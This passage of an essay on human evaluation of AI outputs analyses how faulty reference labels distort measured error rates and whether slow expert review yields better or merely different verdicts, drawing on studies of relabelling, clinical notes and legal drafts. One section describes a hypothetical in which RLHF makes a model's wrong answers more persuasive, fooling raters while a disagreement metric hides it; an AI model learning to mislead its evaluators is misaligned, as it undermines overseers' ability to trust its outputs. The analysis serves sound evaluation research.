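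Re-checking only the disputes can't show how accurate the assessors or GPT-4o are. Among 100 pairs that the assessors judged from scratch, they and GPT-4o disagreed on about 44, and the independent judge would reject the assessor's label on about 30 of those and GPT-4o's on about 22. These are minimum counts, because nobody re-examined the 56 pairs on which the two agreed. If the independent judge would also have rejected 10% of those, both counts would rise by about six.

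Correcting the assessors' labels with the new verdicts would lower GPT-4o's apparent error from 44% to about 22%. The correction could not have raised the error, however poor the verdicts were, because the agreed labels stay as they are. Choosing between the two labels by coin toss would also have cut the error by about half. The evidence that GPT-4o was better than the assessors is that the independent judge chose its label more often than theirs, and one person supplied all of those verdicts.

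The choice of referee also matters. Thakur and colleagues gave the disputed pairs to Llama 3.1 as well, with the same instructions as GPT-4o. Where the assessors had worked from scratch, Llama's agreement with GPT-4o beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.60, compared with 0.29 for the independent person. Both models chose "partly" for about half of the disputed pairs, while the person chose "fully" for half of them, so the models' higher agreement may reflect a shared tendency rather than correct labels.

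### What a faulty reference does to an error rate

The effect of a faulty reference can be worked out when each verdict is a yes or a no, such as whether an answer is correct. Let e be the share of outputs on which the fast rater is actually wrong, and r the share on which the reference is wrong. The two disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the rater alone is wrong on e(1 − r) of the outputs and the reference alone is wrong on r(1 − e). The evaluation error rate that a study would report is the sum:

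apparent error = e(1 − r) + r(1 − e) = r + e(1 − 2r)

Suppose the rater is wrong on 10% of outputs. For r, take 0.11, the largest error rate that QuALITY's second panel would imply for the hard labels:

0.11 + 0.10 × (1 − 0.22) = 0.188

The study would report an error rate of 18.8%, almost double the true rate. More than half of the reported errors (9.9 of the 18.8 points) would be mistakes in the reference. Even a rater who never made a mistake would appear to be wrong 11% of the time.

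A second rater who is wrong on 20% of outputs would appear to be wrong on 26.6%, so the ten-point difference between the two raters shrinks to 7.8 points. In general, the difference is multiplied by 1 − 2r, where r is the reference's error rate. The difference between two models' outputs is also multiplied by 1 − 2r if the reference is equally unreliable for both.

| Reference's error rate | Apparent error of a rater who is wrong 10% of the time | Apparent error of a rater who is wrong 20% of the time | Difference |
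|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 10.0 points |
| 3% | 12.4% | 21.8% | 9.4 points |
| 5.5% | 14.4% | 23.3% | 8.9 points |
| 11% | 18.8% | 26.6% | 7.8 points |
| 20% | 26.0% | 32.0% | 6.0 points |

A smaller difference is harder to distinguish from chance, so when r is 11%, a study needs about 1.6 times as many outputs to detect the same true difference.

The formula can also run backwards, from the reported rate to the rater's true one:

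e = (apparent error − r) / (1 − 2r)

The correction is largest for good raters. If the reference's error rate, r, is 11%, a rater's reported error rate of 18.8% means a true rate of 10%. If r is 3%, the share of official answers that the debaters thought wrong, the true rate is 16.8%. A rater who guesses appears wrong half the time whatever the reference, so rates close to 50% barely change. In the first reading task of Wen and colleagues' RLHF study, the error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%. With r at 11%, the true rates would be about 41% and 61%, so a faulty answer key that met the formula's assumptions would have made the rise look smaller than it was.

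### When both make the same mistake

The formula assumes that the rater's mistakes have nothing to do with the reference's, and the evidence above makes that doubtful. People who read the same story misread the same passage, and a tempting wrong answer tempts slow readers as well as fast ones. If s is the share of outputs on which rater and reference are both wrong, then

apparent error = e + r − 2s

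If the rater's mistakes are independent of the reference's, s is e × r, which gives the earlier formula. If the rater who is wrong 10% of the time makes mistakes only where the reference does too, s is 10% and the apparent error is 1%, so the rater would look nearly perfect in the study. The apparent error is too low whenever the rater shares more than half of the reference's mistakes.

Mistakes shared by fast raters and slow reviewers could hide the effect of training a model on raters' approval. Suppose that before RLHF, fast raters are wrong on 10% of the model's outputs and slow reviewers on 3%, independently. They disagree on 12.4% of outputs. After training, the model's wrong answers are more persuasive, and they fool fast raters on 25% of outputs and slow reviewers on 15%, including 14% where both are fooled. The two now disagree on 12%. A developer who tracked only this disagreement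 would see a slight improvement, although fast raters had become two and a half times as likely to be wrong.

The model's arguments can't influence an answer key written before them, like QuALITY's, but the key can still contain the same mistakes the raters make if the question itself misleads people.

### When the reference is worse for some outputs

Measured error rates can also differ between two groups of outputs that raters judge equally well if the reference is wrong more often for one group, which medical researchers call differential error. Suppose raters are wrong on 10% of the outputs in each group, but the reference is wrong on 3% of the first group and 11% of the second. The measured error rates are then 12.4% and 18.8%, and the 6.4-point gap comes entirely from the reference. QuALITY's easy and hard questions may differ in roughly this way, since the second panel disagreed with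 3.0% of the easy labels and 10.9% of the hard ones. Label errors therefore probably account for part of any extra difficulty that raters seem to have with hard questions.

The formula also treats the reference as equally likely to reject a correct output and to accept a wrong one. FrontierMath's answer keys were far from that. A wrong key makes a correct answer fail, but almost never lets a wrong answer pass, because a model would have to arrive at the same wrong number. If models do equally well on the problems with sound and faulty keys, and k is the share with keys that nobody can match, then

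reported score = true accuracy × (1 − k)

If k were 42%, a model that is right on 90% of problems would score 52%, and one that is right on 45% would score 26%. The difference is multiplied by 1 − k, or 0.58, whereas the factor 1 − 2r would have shrunk it to about a sixth. The ranking doesn't change. Consistent with this, when Epoch corrected the problems, scores rose for all models and the rankings stayed similar. Many of the real errors were ambiguities that a model could sometimes interpret as intended, so the true k was probably lower.

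Finally, both formulas work only if each output is either right or wrong. The debaters found one in ten official answers completely arguable, and about 20% of the answers FutureHouse checked depended on interpretation. For such questions there is no true value of r, and adjusting r only changes the reported number.

A developer can estimate r for its own raters by having two slow reviewers independently judge the same random sample of outputs. The sample has to include outputs on which the fast rater and the first reviewer agreed, since mistakes they share can be found only there. It should also be large enough to estimate r separately for each model or kind of question the developer wants to compare, because a single figure would miss differences in error between them. The two reviewers should work differently. For instance, one could read the answer while the other solves the problem before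 seeing it. Reviewers who use the same method will often miss the same errors, as the mathematicians who first checked FrontierMath apparently did.

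## Tasks with no answer key: a better judgement or a different one

When two reviewers with no time limit disagree about an output, one of them has made an error only if the task has a correct answer. Tasks such as advising on a difficult conversation, summarising a meeting or drafting a contract clause often don't have one. For example, whether a summary should mention a remark about the budget depends on what its reader needs, and two careful people can differ about that.

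### Two views of the slow verdict

According to the considered-judgement position, even when a task has no answer key, the right verdict on an output is the one the rater would endorse after reading it properly, checking what can be checked and hearing the objections. Slow review comes closer to this verdict than a quick rating does, so developers should aim for it.

The best argument for this position is how people treat their own quick verdicts. Suppose a rater approves a letter advising a tenant how to contest an eviction, then notices that it never mentions the deadline for replying. The rater will probably say that the first verdict was a mistake, not that their preferences have changed. The position also doesn't require everyone to agree. Two people could reflect for an hour on a condolence letter and still prefer different versions, but each could check their own quick rating against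 their considered judgement.

The different-judge position is that extra time changes what people judge by. Besides becoming stricter, a slow reviewer may give more weight to content than to clarity. Someone who has worked out what a confusing paragraph means can no longer easily tell how clear it would be to a person reading it once. Most users read a chatbot's answer in seconds, so a quick rater may be a better judge of whether it works for them.

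This position also makes it hard to say what a person would endorse "on reflection". The same rater might reach one verdict after an hour with a critic of the letter and a different one after an hour with its author. Anyone training a model on reflective verdicts has to decide which kind of reflection counts.

The positions disagree about whether a time-limited rater, shown the verdict from extended review, would accept it as the judgement they were trying to make. If they would, the quick rating contained a mistake, but if they would say they were looking for something else, the reviewer has answered a different question.

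### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an answer's tone affects which errors raters notice. They had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and used hidden instructions to make some answers authoritative and others cautious. One group of online workers marked the errors in each answer, and another scored its overall quality from 1 to 5. To estimate the truth, Hosking and colleagues carefully annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

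The workers reported too few factual errors, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

This supports the considered-judgement position, because few raters would defend a verdict after learning that a confident tone had led them to overlook errors. However, the researchers knew what they were testing, and they concede that their annotations aren't strictly unbiased.

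The result for overall quality is harder to interpret. Answers that seemed more assertive also received higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), but Hosking and colleagues can't say whether assertiveness raised the scores or better answers sounded more assertive. They re-annotated errors but not overall quality, so the study doesn't show whether people would still prefer assertive answers if they had more time to think. The preference might partly remain, since people asking for advice can reasonably prefer a firm recommendation to a list of caveats.

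In another test, Hosking and colleagues showed workers some answers that models had written for a different question. The workers rightly marked these down for relevance, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions, neither of which depends on the question. They seem to have formed an overall impression first and then found faults to match it. More time wouldn't necessarily correct this, because a reviewer who starts with a bad impression could use the extra time to find more faults.

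### Doctors who disagree about what counts as an error

Doctors' notes mix facts with judgements about what matters. Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, asked five family doctors to evaluate notes on 57 mock consultations. For each one, the doctors listened to a recording of about ten minutes, took their own notes and then corrected five others, one by the doctor who had held the consultation and four by language models. This was an extended review in which each doctor could replay the recordings and spent about 30 hours in total, or roughly half an hour per consultation.

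The doctors still agreed only weakly. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.54 for the number of incorrect statements in a note and 0.37 for the number of omissions, both below the roughly 0.67 that Krippendorff considers the lowest acceptable value. Moramarco and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to human error and partly to style, since some doctors record everything and others only the most important facts.

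The evaluating doctors found an average of 1.3 incorrect statements even in the notes written by the consulting doctors. Moramarco and colleagues therefore asked the senior clinician who supervised the evaluation to check two of these notes. He agreed with the evaluators about the first, which recorded that the patient's wife and children had all been vomiting, although the patient had said that only one child had. He found nothing wrong with the second. The statements the evaluators had marked as incorrect were medical conditions that the consulting doctor had inferred but the patient had never mentioned.

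Replaying the recording settles the first case but not the second, because there the evaluators and the senior clinician presumably heard the same words but disagreed about whether a note may include a doctor's inferences. Moramarco and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the task has a single correct answer. They re-checked only two notes, so nobody knows how many of the other disputes were of each kind.

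Although the doctors agreed only weakly about single notes, their verdicts can still give a developer a usable ranking of who writes better notes. On average, the doctors found three times as many incorrect statements in the models' notes as in the human ones (3.9 against 1.3), and more omissions (6.6 against 3.9).

### Lawyers with two minutes per comparison

Legal drafts raise the same problem. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, judge model-written work on 30 realistic tasks, such as summarising a credit agreement or planning a reply to a motion. The researchers tested whether experts judge better by choosing between two outputs or by scoring each against a rubric, a list of criteria worth set numbers of points. They created differences in quality by instructing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write at an "excellent",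 "good" or "intermediate" level, then checked how often the lawyers' verdicts followed that order.

The lawyers' instructions limited each evaluation to 20 minutes, even if a precise answer seemed to need longer. Some tasks came with documents of over 100 pages, which the lawyers could skim or search, and the instructions advised that most evaluations didn't require reading them in full. The limit hardly mattered, since the median comparison took 1.9 minutes and the median rubric score 4.7 minutes. In half of the comparisons, one output was at least 595 words longer than the other, and an ordinary reader would need more than two minutes for the extra words alone. The lawyers had often seen one of the outputs in an earlier comparison, but many must still have skimmed.

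When the lawyers compared two outputs, they chose the higher-level one 66.9% of the time. It received the higher rubric score in only 54.2% of cases, counting ties as half. The higher-level output was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so a lawyer who always picked the longer output would have chosen the higher-level one almost every time.

Yang and colleagues therefore kept the "excellent" output in 300 pairs, replaced the weaker one with a new version that was longer than the excellent one, and had 12 of the lawyers judge the pairs again. The lawyers had originally preferred the excellent output 70.3% of the time, but now they preferred it 43.7% of the time. If length helps any output by the same amount, the excellent outputs would win about 57% of comparisons at equal length, the midpoint of the two figures. Length would then account for about two-thirds of their original lead over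 50%.

On the considered-judgement view, lawyers who hadn't read everything used length as a shortcut. But the longer versions may have contained more useful analysis, which would be a good reason to prefer them. A researcher could test this by having the lawyers read the same 300 pairs in full. If they went back to preferring the excellent outputs, length had misled them when they were hurrying.

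Lawyers with four to seven years in practice chose the higher-level output 74% of the time, while those with 20 years or more did so only 56% of the time. The most senior group had seven members, so its figure may be due to chance. These lawyers may also have been less impressed by length, or may value different things in a draft. Counting them as the worst judges assumes that the instruction given to Claude defines good legal work. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that every method of eliciting a judgement is itself a definition of quality.

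### What happens when people give reasons

Slow reviewers often have to justify their verdicts, and psychologists have found that giving reasons can change a preference. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students rate strawberry jams. Some first wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, and the others wrote about something unrelated. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the ratings of students who hadn't given reasons had a correlation of 0.55 with those of trained tasters, compared with 0.11 for students who had.

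In a second study, 243 students chose university courses. Those who analysed their reasons again moved away from expert opinion, and so did those who evaluated every attribute of every course. Wilson and Schooler suggest that going through all the attributes makes the options look more alike. Similarly, when Yang and colleagues' lawyers used rubrics, about three-quarters of the comparisons on a single criterion ended in a tie.

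The MIT Press Reader article, whose authors doubt that people decide better without conscious thought, points out weaknesses in the jam study. Most students gave their reasons only after tasting all five jams, so they may have been describing muddled memories. In an early version, five students gave reasons straight after each tasting, and their ratings agreed more closely with the experts', but five people are too few to show much. Students who thought the experimenters were checking their consistency may also have adjusted their ratings to fit the reasons they had written.

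Agreement with experts is a questionable standard for taste, because a person who prefers a jam that experts dislike hasn't made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accepted this objection in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* and asked people how satisfied they were with their own choices. They had 43 students rate five posters, two by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous ones, and then let each student take one home. Half of the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. Of the students who gave no reasons, 95% took an art poster, compared with 64% of those who gave reasons. About 25 days later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters (p = 0.02), although both groups had liked their chosen posters about equally at the time.

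Wilson and colleagues suggest that people asked for reasons mention whatever is easy to put into words, such as a dull subject, and temporarily adopt the opinion those reasons imply, before returning to their usual way of seeing the poster. The finding is the best evidence for the different-judge position, because it was the reflective verdict that people later regretted.

Reviewers of legal drafts may be less vulnerable to this effect. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which giving reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics, but not the attitudes of those who knew a lot. The experiments also varied what people thought about, not how long they thought, since the comparison groups filled in a questionnaire on another topic.

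Later studies have given little support to a related claim, that distraction leads to better complex decisions than careful thought. In an early experiment, 60% of distracted participants chose the best of four imaginary cars, against 25% of those who deliberated. In a later experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option whichever way they decided. But the later experiment tested distraction rather than reason-giving, so it doesn't overturn the jam or poster results. In other studies the MIT Press Reader article describes, most people chose the option that best fitted their own stated priorities, whether they decided at once, after thinking or after a distraction. That counts against the idea that extra thinking time by itself changes people's criteria.

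### Telling the two positions apart

The evidence suggests that extended review gives a better judgement when the reviewer can point to something the rater overlooked, like the healthy wife in the doctor's note. If the reviewer's reasons are about what to include or how a text should feel, the evidence suggests the judgement is different rather than better. Most verdicts on advice or drafts involve both kinds of reason, and four tests could help to separate them.

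| Test | Expected if slow review is a better judgement | Expected if it is a different judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Compare independent slow reviewers with each other | They agree more often than quick raters do | They disagree about as often as quick raters do |
| Show quick raters the slow verdict and its reasons | They accept it, and reject equally fluent reasons for the opposite verdict | They keep their verdict, or accept whichever reasons they see |
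| Follow up what happens to the output's users | Slow verdicts predict the results better | Quick verdicts predict them as well or better |
| Give raters more time with only one side of the case | They find the gaps themselves | They move towards the side they hear |

**Convergence.** Researchers have measured agreement among slow reviewers and among quick ones, but not in the same study. Moramarco and colleagues studied only slow reviewers. Yang and colleagues studied lawyers who mostly worked quickly, and pairs of them chose the same quality level 55.3% of the time. If each lawyer had independently chosen the higher level 66.9% of the time, pairs would have agreed 55.7% of the time (0.669² + 0.331²), so the lawyers shared little beyond a lean towards the higher level. However, they usually saw different versions of the outputs, which would reduce their agreement.

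Even a complete test would need careful interpretation. Slow reviewers may converge because they learned the same professional habits, and a failure to converge wouldn't refute the view that considered judgement is personal. Someone who holds that view could instead have each rater review the same outputs twice, some weeks apart, and check whether the slow verdicts are more stable than the quick ones. The poster study suggests that they may not be on matters of taste.

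**Accepting the reasons.** The senior clinician's check resembles this test, but he was a third person. He accepted the evaluators' corrections to one note and rejected their corrections to the other. OpenAI's contractors often lowered "flawless" ratings after reading a model's critique, but other people had given those ratings. Acceptance alone is also weak evidence, because participants who questioned a single adviser about COVID-19 claims became less accurate when the adviser argued for the wrong answer.

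A better version would give half the raters the reviewer's real reasons and the other half equally polished reasons for the opposite verdict. If 60% changed their minds after the real reasons and 20% after the others, the reviewer had probably noticed something the raters cared about. If the figures were 60% and 55%, the raters were being swayed by any polished argument. None of the studies discussed so far included this control.

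The poster study tested judgements against later outcomes, and the people who had reflected did worse. The study was small, though, and a poster only has to please its owner. In law, winning is a poor measure of a brief's quality. Yang and colleagues point out that a strong brief can lose because of bad facts or an unsympathetic judge. How much a supervising lawyer rewrites a draft before sending it would be a more direct measure of whether the draft served its purpose. Moramarco and colleagues recorded something similar, the time doctors took to correct each note, which had a correlation of 0.80 with the number of errors and omissions they reported. But the same doctors supplied both figures, and adding an omitted fact takes time whether or not a patient would ever have needed it.

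In Michael and colleagues' study, judges in consultancies, who heard only one side, had longer sessions than judges in debates and were still less accurate. The judges decided when to stop, so the least certain may have continued longest, and the questions had official answers, unlike most requests for advice. To study advice, a researcher could randomly assign raters to spend five minutes or an hour with an answer and its justification, either with or without a critic's objections. If the extra time made raters approve the answer more often without the objections and less often with them, the verdict would depend mainly on which arguments the raters had heard. A developer would then do better to pay for the critic than for the extra 55 minutes.
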